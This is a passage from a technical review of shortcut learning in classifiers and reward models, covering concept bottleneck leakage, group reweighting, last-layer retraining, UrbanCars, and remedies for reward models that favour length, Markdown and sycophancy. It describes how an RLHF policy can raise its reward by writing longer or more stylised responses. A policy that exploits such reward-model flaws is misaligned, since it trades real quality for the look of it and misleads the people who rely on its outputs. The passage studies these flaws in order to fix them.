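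When the concepts were produced automatically, replacing the models' concept predictions with the true values made the models less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues instead replaced the predictions with the same predictions rounded. For the list written by a language model, this lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 7.8 points, exactly as much as the true values did. For the machine-labelled parts, rounding caused 11.3 of the 14.7 points lost. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the decimals, as in the grading example. In a single run on photographs of 25 bird species, correcting every automatically labelled concept also lowered accuracy, from 84.8% to 44.5%, while correcting human-labelled ones raised it from 39.6% to 70.6%.

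The effect of corrections also depends on their source. A simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of the robot questions correctly. With the concepts from the true rule, the expert's corrections raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points, while the language model's lowered it by 0.8. The language model's mistakes were mostly about whether a robot had knees, which the concept predictor could not detect either. The language model's answers were therefore guesses on the concept that most often needed correcting.

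### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual training never creates a bottleneck, because it requires each part of the representation to predict its own concept but doesn't penalise any other information that part carries. In the extreme case, the part reserved for wing colour could encode the whole picture. They propose a penalty that pulls each part towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent. The loss then rises if the wing-colour part differs between two birds with the same wing colour.

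The argument holds for joint training with continuous concepts, as the 99.9% accuracy on object shapes shows, but "never" is too strong. A label predictor that was trained on true concept values and receives only zeros and ones can get at most ten bits of information about a picture from ten concepts. Part of the evidence also concerns information that is encoded but not used. An autoregressive variant, which predicts concepts one after another, kept as much unlisted information in its representation as the standard model (both removed about 28% of the uncertainty). But it was one of the variants that identified only 24.2% of the shapes, so little of that information can have reached its label predictor.

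Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concept models leak and argues that some leakage is necessary. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts misses information in the picture about the label and has to be less accurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the representation supplies the missing information and also keeps each listed concept in a separate component that a person can change without affecting the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises label errors made after replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values.

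The main test used bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. A hybrid with 500 extra, unnamed activations and the added loss was 73.3% accurate, predicted the concepts almost equally well, and improved when someone corrected its concept predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' label predictors. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, while two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.45.

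This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil corrections, but much weaker evidence about which attributes the hybrid relies on. An activation contributes its weight multiplied by its value, so an unnamed activation with a small weight can still matter if its values are large, and 500 small contributions can add up to a large one. The hybrid's 26-point advantage must also come largely from the unnamed activations, since its concept predictions were no better. Those activations could encode the shape of a tail or the colour of the water behind the bird. Espinosa Zarlenga regards shortcut learning as a legitimate concern but sets it aside because it affects all neural networks. Someone who adopted a concept model to rule out shortcuts therefore still doesn't know whether the model uses them.

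A model that improves when a concept is corrected may not have relied on that concept beforehand. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the correction loss but no concept loss, overwriting 22 of its internal activations with true concept values during training. The network learned to improve when given those values, but nothing in it forced its uncorrected decisions to depend on those activations.

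Parisini and colleagues describe another way a correction can help for the wrong reason. For each concept, a concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers from the picture, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the list that matches the truth. In two of five datasets, the matching list carried more information about the label than the other. Correcting "wing colour" could therefore help the label predictor identify the species using information unrelated to wings. They also cite earlier experiments in which removing up to 90% of the listed concepts barely changed such a model's accuracy on birds.

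The robot data partly test the defence. With the annotators' incomplete list, the concept embedding model was 85.8% accurate before corrections and the standard model 77.6%, so the extra information helped. After every concept had been corrected, the concept embedding model was 87.6% accurate and the standard model 85.7%, still no better than the ordinary network. A probe trained on robots with the unlisted foot shapes predicted from the embeddings whether their feet were pointed or flat with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on the familiar shapes were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unlisted ones. The embeddings therefore encoded the missing attribute, but not in a form that a label predictor trained on the familiar shapes could use reliably.

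### What the remedies cost

Rounding concepts to yes or no, combined with independent training, prevents the decimals from carrying extra information. This need not reduce accuracy much when the concept list is complete. Parisini and colleagues found that a label predictor given all the true concepts could identify every bird in their data. After they removed a large part of the list, its best accuracy was 84%. Rounding also discards uncertainty about the concepts, since a concept predicted at 0.51 then counts as much as one predicted at 0.99.

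The penalty from Almudévar and colleagues has a similar price, which grows with its strength. They also tested two designs that model how concepts depend on one another, the autoregressive variant and a stochastic one. The table gives label accuracy:

| Model | Object shapes | Everyday objects | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
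| Strongest penalty | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| Autoregressive | 24.2% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Stochastic | 24.2% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 91.8% |

Accuracy drops from 99.9% to about 24% when the label predictor has to rely on the concepts themselves and they carry little information about the label. Elsewhere accuracy mostly falls by a few percentage points, and the stochastic model was slightly more accurate than the standard one on the animal data. The two dependence models also restrict what reaches the label predictor, so these figures do not isolate the effect of modelling dependence.

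When black bills and black wings are correlated in training, a model that captures dependence between concepts can treat a black bill as evidence of black wings. This usually improves the concept predictions and makes one correction useful for several concepts, but it also pushes the wing prediction towards black for a bird with a black bill and brown wings.

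## Changing which attribute a classifier uses

Naming concepts does not change the correlations in the training data. To make a classifier use a different attribute, engineers can change how much each training example counts, refit part of the network, or block an attribute during training. If one of these changes makes the classifier switch from the shortcut attribute to the intended one, then whatever the engineers altered had helped determine which attribute the classifier used.

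### Giving conflict inputs more weight

Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 pairs are conflict pairs, in which the shorter answer is correct. Group reweighting multiplies the loss on each of them by 19, so together they count as much as the 950 ordinary pairs. Length then predicts only half of the weighted marks. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's growth equation for the XOR model, the shortcut weight has no tendency to grow when the conflict share is 50%, even at the start of training.

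Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights as training proceeds. For groups $g$ defined by label and shortcut attribute, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest worst-group loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\mid g\right].$$

In practice it keeps raising the weight of the groups on which the network currently does badly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) compares it with other methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the shortcut, since blond men make up only 1% of the data. The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the training set.

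| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Balanced subset | 89.1% | – | 85.6% | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary, then new last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

These gains required few conflict inputs. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures show a bird on the wrong background, and the smaller of the two mismatched groups has 56. The balanced subset keeps 56 pictures from every group, 224 in all. A network trained on those 224 did 14 points better in its worst group than one trained on everything. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the one trained on the subset did not learn to recognise birds from 224 pictures alone. Warstadt and colleagues' more heavily pretrained language models also needed only a small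 share of conflict inputs to switch to relying on grammar.

Extra weight is less effective if the network can memorise the exceptions. In the earlier example with ten conflict pairs among 2,000, the grader fitted those ten by their incidental wording and still judged new pairs by length. Multiplying the loss on the ten pairs by 19 would not prevent this for long. The learning signal from a pair with margin $m$ would become $19/(1+e^m)$, which for large $m$ is about the same as the signal from an unweighted pair whose margin is smaller by $\ln 19\approx2.9$. The grader can therefore cancel the weight by memorising the ten pairs well enough to raise their margins by that amount. Discarding ordinary pairs is harder to cancel, because length then no longer fits most of the data. Penalising large margins, as Puli and colleagues proposed, also reduces the benefit of memorising.

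### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues propose the method in the last row of the table. They train a network normally, then keep every layer fixed except the last, which they replace with a new one fitted to a small set of held-out examples in which all groups are equally large. The new layer is in effect a linear probe whose output replaces the classifier's, so it can only use attributes that the network already encodes. Its success on Waterbirds and CelebA is good evidence that the original networks encoded the intended attribute but gave it too little weight.

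A test with altered pictures supports the same conclusion. A network trained on Waterbirds was 73.8% accurate in its worst group, but 93.7% accurate when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network they trained without conflict inputs was 38.4% accurate on the normal test pictures and 94% accurate on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

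The networks may have learned about birds from ImageNet rather than from training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a small network from scratch on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit on top as the shortcut. When the digit always matched the label, the network scored 0% in its worst group. A new last layer could still classify the lower picture with high accuracy when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. When the lower picture was a photograph of a car or truck, worst-group accuracy with the new layer reached only 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

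Du found a similar limit in the dataset where the digit narrowed four labels to two. Fitting a new last layer to pictures with every combination of digit and photograph raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, but a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.75%. Du suggests the intermediate layers had lost some of the information about the photographs.

This failure can also occur when the correlation is imperfect. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), each matching the label 95% of the time. Refitting the last layer on pictures with randomised shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network on such pictures gave 71.3%. With a pretrained network and photographs of birds, refitting gave 95.7%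 and retraining gave 98.2%. The last layer seems to be the main problem when the network has already learned the intended attribute in pretraining, and only part of the problem otherwise.

Even with pretraining, a new last layer may only partly shift the classifier's preference. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of cases. After Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on repainted photographs, in which texture no longer helps, it did so in 34.0%. Training the whole network on those photographs gives 81.4%.

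### Training models to disagree

Reweighting can't help when the conflict groups are empty, as in the company's original 1,000 pairs. The company may still have unlabelled conflict inputs, such as answers from the school where good students write briefly. Lee and colleagues train several models that fit the training labels but disagree on unlabelled data, then use a few labels to choose among them.

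For two graders, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities they assign to answer A being the better one. A simple way to reward disagreement is to add this loss on each unlabelled pair:

$$-\log\bigl[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\bigr].$$

The loss is close to zero on conflict pairs when one grader confidently judges correctness and the other confidently judges length. On ordinary pairs the two graders should agree, but the loss pushes them apart, so the result depends on which unlabelled pairs the company collects.

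Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, apply the pressure at the training inputs instead. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how much the output would change with each number in the input. Written for two models and one training input, their loss has the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}L_{\text{pred}}(f_i)+\lambda\cos^2(\nabla f_1,\nabla f_2)+\mu\sum_{i=1}^{2}\lVert P\nabla f_i-\nabla f_i\rVert^2.$$

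The $\lambda$ term is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular, meaning that the models respond to different small changes in the input. $P$ projects a gradient onto the directions in which natural inputs vary, which the researchers learn from unlabelled examples. Without the $\mu$ term, two models could both grade purely by length and still have perpendicular gradients, if one gave a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1 to an input feature that is always zero.

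In the toy grader, any two perpendicular weight vectors that both fit the fully correlated training pairs disagree on every conflict pair. For example, suppose the first grader weights correctness and length by $(3,1)$ and the second by $(-1,3)$. On a conflict pair, the first scores the correct answer 2 points above the other answer, and the second scores it 4 points below. One label on a conflict pair would then select $(3,1)$, which still gives length a third of the weight of correctness. The method finds graders that differ, but it doesn't guarantee that either uses a single attribute.

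Two models are also too few when the data contain more than two predictive attributes. Teney and colleagues built a collage dataset with four predictive signals, and note that methods limited to two models could not separate them all. They also obtained three models for answering questions about photographs. These models gave the same answers on most training and validation data but apparently relied on different parts of the picture. The evidence for this difference is a kind of saliency map, which is weaker than evidence from editing the picture. Someone must still choose among the models, using labelled data from outside the training distribution or knowledge of the task.

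### Blocking an attribute during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, removes a concept's direction from a model's activations during fine-tuning. This makes the attribute unavailable to the model, even though the attribute still predicts the label as well as before. The method needs no new training examples.

The two-scale example shows why the effect could outlast the training. If length is set to zero throughout training, the output is the weight on correctness, which rises to 1 instead of stopping at 0.2. The weight on length gets no gradient and stays at zero, so the classifier still ignores length after the company restores it. But a pretrained model may start with some weight on length, and training with length blocked would not reduce that weight.

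The optional last step of SHIFT is closely related. Marks and colleagues retrained their classifier with the gender units switched off, but they kept the units off afterwards. Both methods can remove much of the intended attribute if the direction or units they block also carry it.

### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one known shortcut, but real photographs may have many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. Each picture shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the classifier must tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other. Only 20 of the 8,000 training pictures (0.25%) have both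 mismatched.

The researchers then gave each method labels for both shortcuts or for only one. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the training mixture to pictures with the mismatch named:

| Training | Accuracy on the training mixture | Background | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
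| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Balanced subset, background labelled | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced subset, object labelled | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

Whichever shortcut had labels, the drop for the other at least doubled. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut amplifies reliance on the other.

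Alavi offers another explanation, in which reliance on the second shortcut need not change. Suppose a classifier scores the right answer by starting with 3 points for the car, then adding 2 for the background and 4 for the object if they match the car, or subtracting those points if they don't. The classifier is correct when the score is positive. If only the object is mismatched, the score is $3+2-4=1$, so the classifier is correct. If training removes the background's 2 points, the score falls to $3-4=-1$ and the classifier is wrong, because the background no longer helps offset the object, which still counts for 4. If both are mismatched, the same change raises the score from −3 to −1, which improves the worst case but leaves the classifier wrong. In general, suppressing a shortcut of strength $s$ that favors the right answer makes the classifier fail on a group if that group's score was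 above zero and no greater than $s$.

The published UrbanCars figures suggest that both explanations are partly right. Based on the gaps and group sizes, a mismatched object lowers accuracy by about 33 points with ordinary training, 41 with group DRO and background labels, and 38 with the balanced subset, when matching and mismatched backgrounds count equally. A mismatched background lowers accuracy by 37 points with ordinary training, 44 with group DRO and object labels, and 64 with the balanced subset. Both methods produce larger drops than ordinary training, so reliance did increase somewhat, but by much less than the gaps in the table. The balanced subsets contain only about 800 pictures, which may explain part of the increase to 64.

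The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many training pictures labelled "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and that adding one to the test pictures cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. On pictures of real cartons, adding the watermark raised accuracy by 30 points before training to reduce reliance on texture and by 36 points after it. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point difference is equivalent to three pictures.

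Later replications support the basic pattern. Alavi added a watermark to pictures of birds on land or water, so that both the watermark and the background predicted the label. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when only the background was randomised, to 85.8% when only the watermark was, and to 98.2% when both were. In pictures of cats and dogs with eight shortcuts, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where the only misleading shortcuts were among the other four.

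A study that reports only the worst group's accuracy can therefore miss the effect. For example, *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 71.6% on UrbanCars for its method, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training, but these figures can't show whether accuracy fell for another group. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to reduce several shortcuts in transformers, says the effects of interactions between shortcuts are still unknown.

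The fixes that work best require someone to know the shortcuts. Li and colleagues fit a separate last layer for each kind of edit, such as a swapped background, and another classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets for a given picture. On UrbanCars this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Alavi's method proposes edits, keeps those that change the current model's output and pass a check that the label is still correct, retrains the model on the edited pictures, and repeats. With exact edits, this raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 94.1%. Fitting a new last layer to balanced data reached 86.9%, but Alavi did not tune the competing methods.

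The check matters because bad edits can make the classifier less accurate. Worst-group accuracy was 93.4% when the edits randomised only the background, but fell to 63.4% when 5% of them swapped the bird and kept the old label. Edits can also fail by leaving the shortcut in place. When image-generating software made the edits, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits across the datasets changed the type of background, and accuracy on UrbanCars reached 72.0%.

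## Whether reward models grade by quality or by style

Researchers deliberately added most of the shortcuts in these image experiments. Reward models, which grade responses to train language models, learn their shortcuts from ordinary preference data, where nobody records whether a response was chosen for its quality or its style.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to build a reward model, which is to fine-tune a language model that can already answer questions. The model's existing layers turn a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of activations $h$. A new linear layer, the reward head, turns $h$ into a single number, the reward $r(x,y)=w\cdot h$.

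Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the preferred response $y^+$ in a training pair beats the rejected response $y^-$ is

$$p=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and training minimises the average of $-\log p$. If the preferred response leads by 2, its probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. As with the toy grader, only the size of the lead matters, so a lead from style counts as much as a lead from quality.

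In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that get high rewards from the reward model. If the reward model relies on length, the policy can raise its reward by writing longer responses.

### A mild lean in the data

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from Singhal and colleagues on open preference datasets. The longer response is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, but rewards from models trained on such data correlate strongly with length. Some of this correlation may arise because longer responses are often better, the problem that RATE's double rewriting addresses.

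*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used controlled pairs of responses to test five attributes: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vagueness. Models favoured the response with the exaggerated attribute in more than 60% of cases. On average, the attributes correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. If the reward model had simply amplified the pattern in these human judgements, its correlation would also be negative, so it must have learned its preferences from something other than judgements like these.

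Collecting more pairs from the same source may not help. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model but uses a loss of the same form. For one intended attribute $c$ and one shortcut attribute $s$, their result for small leads makes the weight on the shortcut proportional to

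$$\mu_s-\frac{\Sigma_{sc}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c.$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the preferred response's average leads in the intended attribute and the shortcut, and $\Sigma_{sc}/\Sigma_{cc}$ is the shortcut lead predicted by a lead of 1 in the intended attribute. More data improve the estimate of this quantity but do not shrink it.

Moya and colleagues say that the weight on length is generically nonzero, meaning that it is zero only if the two terms happen to cancel. But cancellation need not be rare. The terms would cancel exactly if length were linearly related to correctness and otherwise random, and markers judged only by correctness. The weight is nonzero when length predicts the marks beyond what the measured quality explains, for example because markers like long answers or because the model detects quality imperfectly.

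### A conflict test for style

RM-Bench is a benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety in which style and correctness sometimes conflict. It starts with pairs of detailed responses formatted in Markdown (headings, lists and bold type), one right and one wrong. A language model rewrote each response as detailed plain text and as a short answer. Pairing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons. In three "Easy" comparisons the right response has the richer style, in three "Normal" ones the styles match, and in three "Hard" ones the wrong response has the richer style.

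Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on a public set of about 75,000 pairs. Across five training runs, it chose the right response in an average of 87.6% of Easy comparisons, 70.6% of Normal ones and 42.4% of Hard ones.

Random guessing would score 50% in each. A score below 50% on the Hard comparisons means that the reward model usually gives the higher reward to the wrong response with the richer style, so training a policy on those rewards could favour such responses over plainer correct ones. The reward model scored 29.9% on chat, 29.1% on code and 21.4% on mathematics, and only its high safety scores raised the average to 42.4%.

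A grader with imperfect evidence about correctness could reasonably lose some accuracy on Hard comparisons. Suppose its evidence is normally distributed and gives 70.6% accuracy when styles match, and that the longer response independently wins 60% of training pairs. The ideal rule would then add $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ to the log-odds favoring the longer response, and would score about 82% on Easy comparisons and 57% on Hard ones. Even if the longer response won 63% of the time, the Hard score would be about 52%. This rough calculation leaves out Markdown, but it suggests that the reward model relies on style more than a mild preference for length in the training pairs would justify.

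### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues reduced this reliance by changing how much each training pair counts. Their method, called patterning, starts by sampling many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model. If the copies with a lower loss on training pair $z$ also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard comparisons, giving $z$ more weight should lower the Hard loss. The measure of this effect is the susceptibility

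$$\chi_z(\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell_z-L\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on one set of comparisons, $\ell_z$ is the loss on the training pair and $L$ is the average training loss.

The researchers then chose a target, raising the Easy loss and lowering the Normal and Hard losses in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. They computed the smallest changes in the pairs' weights that should shift the losses in this direction. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for these pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the reweighted pairs. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, before and after:

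| Category | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

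The Hard score rose by 14.2 points and the Easy score fell by 14.0, as one would expect if the model had stopped relying on an attribute that helps on Easy and hurts on Hard. The gap between the two scores disappeared in chat but stayed at 44 points in code.

The researchers used RM-Bench as both the target and the test, so these gains may overstate the improvement elsewhere. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell from 77.4% to 76.0%, and they had also consulted that benchmark when choosing their settings. The new weights did more than penalise length, since their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23. A reweighting based on length alone overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy much more.

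### When the longer response deserves to win

The largest loss in the table is for safety prompts that the model should answer. For these prompts, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is usually a short refusal, so length is a real sign of quality. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell by 44.1 points, almost to chance. It also fell by 16.8 points when styles matched, so the reweighting had damaged more than the reward model's sensitivity to style.

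Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. By changing how they treated this small class of pairs, they confirmed that it largely accounted for the collapse. They also tried a finer target with separate losses for each category and difficulty, which raised the overall Hard score by 10.2 points and lowered the Easy score by only 5.6, but reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

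Length can be informative in other tasks too. Explaining the reasoning behind an exam answer takes words, and an honest answer to an uncertain question may need a qualification. Making a grader ignore length completely could therefore discard evidence about completeness. A better aim is for length to have no effect when the content is equally good. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) adopt a version of this aim in *One Bias After Another*, requiring that extra words alone not make a wrong answer beat a correct one.

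One study tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and with a wordier version of the correct answer. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. An older model favoured wordiness, but several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses and may have overcorrected. Penalising length further would make such a model worse.

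### Removing style from the activations

Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model instead of retraining it. For length, they find a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, from the average difference in final activations between wordy and concise correct answers to the same questions. They then remove the activations' component along $p$. Since the reward head is linear, the new reward is

$$r'=w\cdot h-(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h).$$

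The edit subtracts the amount of $p$ in the response, multiplied by how strongly the reward head responds to it.

This narrowed the gap between concise and wordy answers without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It also reduced a bias against hedging. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. The edit also worked for answer position, but it did little to reduce sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that a single direction doesn't capture these last two attributes well.

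*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find which parts of the activations to edit. The researchers had a language model write 500 responses in Markdown and again in plain text with the same words. They chose ten autoencoder units whose activity rose strongly and consistently with Markdown, then set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. Across six reward models, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points, while Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and Normal accuracy by 1.0. The edit targets only formatting, but RM-Bench also varies length, so one would not expect it to close the whole gap between Easy and Hard accuracy.

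Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every response. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, and they concluded that effective debiasing requires sparse units. The comparison does not support such a general claim. In a linear network, subtracting the same vector from both responses would lower both rewards equally and leave the ranking unchanged, so this edit could not remove reliance on style. Fein and colleagues removed each response's own component along a direction, which worked for several attributes without an autoencoder.

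The units transferred only partly between reward models, which can encode Markdown in the same units but use them differently. Units chosen on one model raised another's Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%.

### Training on ties

Another remedy, which Moya and colleagues call tie training, adds pairs of responses with the same quality but different styles. A random draw decides which response in each pair is marked as preferred.

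In the toy grader, a tie could consist of two correct answers, one longer than the other. The longer one leads by $w_l$. Since each answer is equally likely to be marked as better, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(w_l)+\log\sigma(-w_l)\right].$$

This is 2.02 for the grader that judges only by length, with $w_l=4$, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at $w_l=0$. The company's original 1,000 pairs constrained only the sum $w_c+w_l$, so adding ties would make the grader rely on correctness without any conflict pairs. Someone would still have to know that the two answers in each tie were equally good.

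When length carries extra information about the marks, ties reduce its weight but do not eliminate it. If ordinary pairs make up a share $\alpha$ of the data, and the shortcut attributes vary independently and equally, Moya and colleagues' bound on the remaining fraction of the weight is

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how much the responses' shortcut attributes differ in ordinary pairs and in ties. With 25% ties, the bound is 75% if these are equal and 37.5% if $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$. Ties with a large contrast in style therefore do more.

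The researchers tested this on a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while attributes such as building age and lobby size merely correlated with quality in training. The table gives accuracy:

| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
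| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

With ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. If the model still relied on the shortcut attributes, it would have done worse when the correlation was reversed, so either the ties overcorrected slightly or the two test sets differed in difficulty.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, found that well-chosen ties work better than random ones. If a model already gives both responses in a tie the same reward, training on that tie changes nothing. The researchers therefore selected the ties with the largest difference in reward. In another hotel task with reversed correlations, training on 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. When the shortcut was the number of emojis in a response, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers knew the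 shortcut attributes and could edit them directly. They leave open how to build reliable ties from natural preference data.

The value of a tie also depends on how accurately people judge its two responses to be equal. In the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter raised the case where people can tell only whether a response looks good after careful inspection, not whether it is good. A reply agreed that ties could then make the model rely less on how good a response looks at first glance, but could not make it judge better than people do after careful inspection.

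Methods that don't require anyone to name the shortcut have a similar limit. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that differences between markers can reveal the intended attributes, under assumptions that include linear reward functions, that every marker uses all the intended attributes, and that no shortcut influences every marker. If all the markers favour long answers, their marks can't be used to separate length from quality. Yang and colleagues train a network to split its activations into a part that predicts preferences and a part that doesn't. Length could easily end up in the predictive part, because it predicts preferences.

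### A shorter answer with more confidence

Even if an edit removes reliance on length, training a policy with the edited reward may strengthen another shortcut attribute, much as suppressing the background in UrbanCars increased reliance on the object. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study this problem. They measure a reward model's reliance on a list of attributes $\Phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K)$ by fitting its reward $\tilde R$ with a weighted sum of them on a fixed set of responses, the audit data:

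$$g=\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\Phi\tilde R].$$

The basic repair for attribute $i$ subtracts its fitted contribution:

$$\tilde R'=\tilde R-g_i\phi_i.$$

On the audit data, this makes the reliance on attribute $i$ exactly zero and leaves the other fitted weights unchanged. The policy's other attributes may still change.

Suppose a reward equals twice the length plus the confidence of a response, both on standardised scales. The repair removes length, leaving a reward equal to confidence. RLHF raises the reward but penalises departures from the starting policy, with a strength $\beta$. If the starting policy's attributes follow bell curves with covariance matrix $S$, the best policy shifts their averages by $Sg/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the shifts are:

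| Correlation of length and confidence in the starting policy | Before the repair: length, confidence | After the repair: length, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, 1 |

If confidence and length are uncorrelated, the repair doesn't change the policy's confidence. If they are negatively correlated, the repair makes the policy more confident, because hedging adds words and the reward for length had encouraged it. The fitted weight on confidence is 1 in every case, so it can't be used to predict this increase.

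Lamparth and colleagues observed a change of this kind in a real policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). The table compares training without a penalty to training with the largest one, averaged over four runs:

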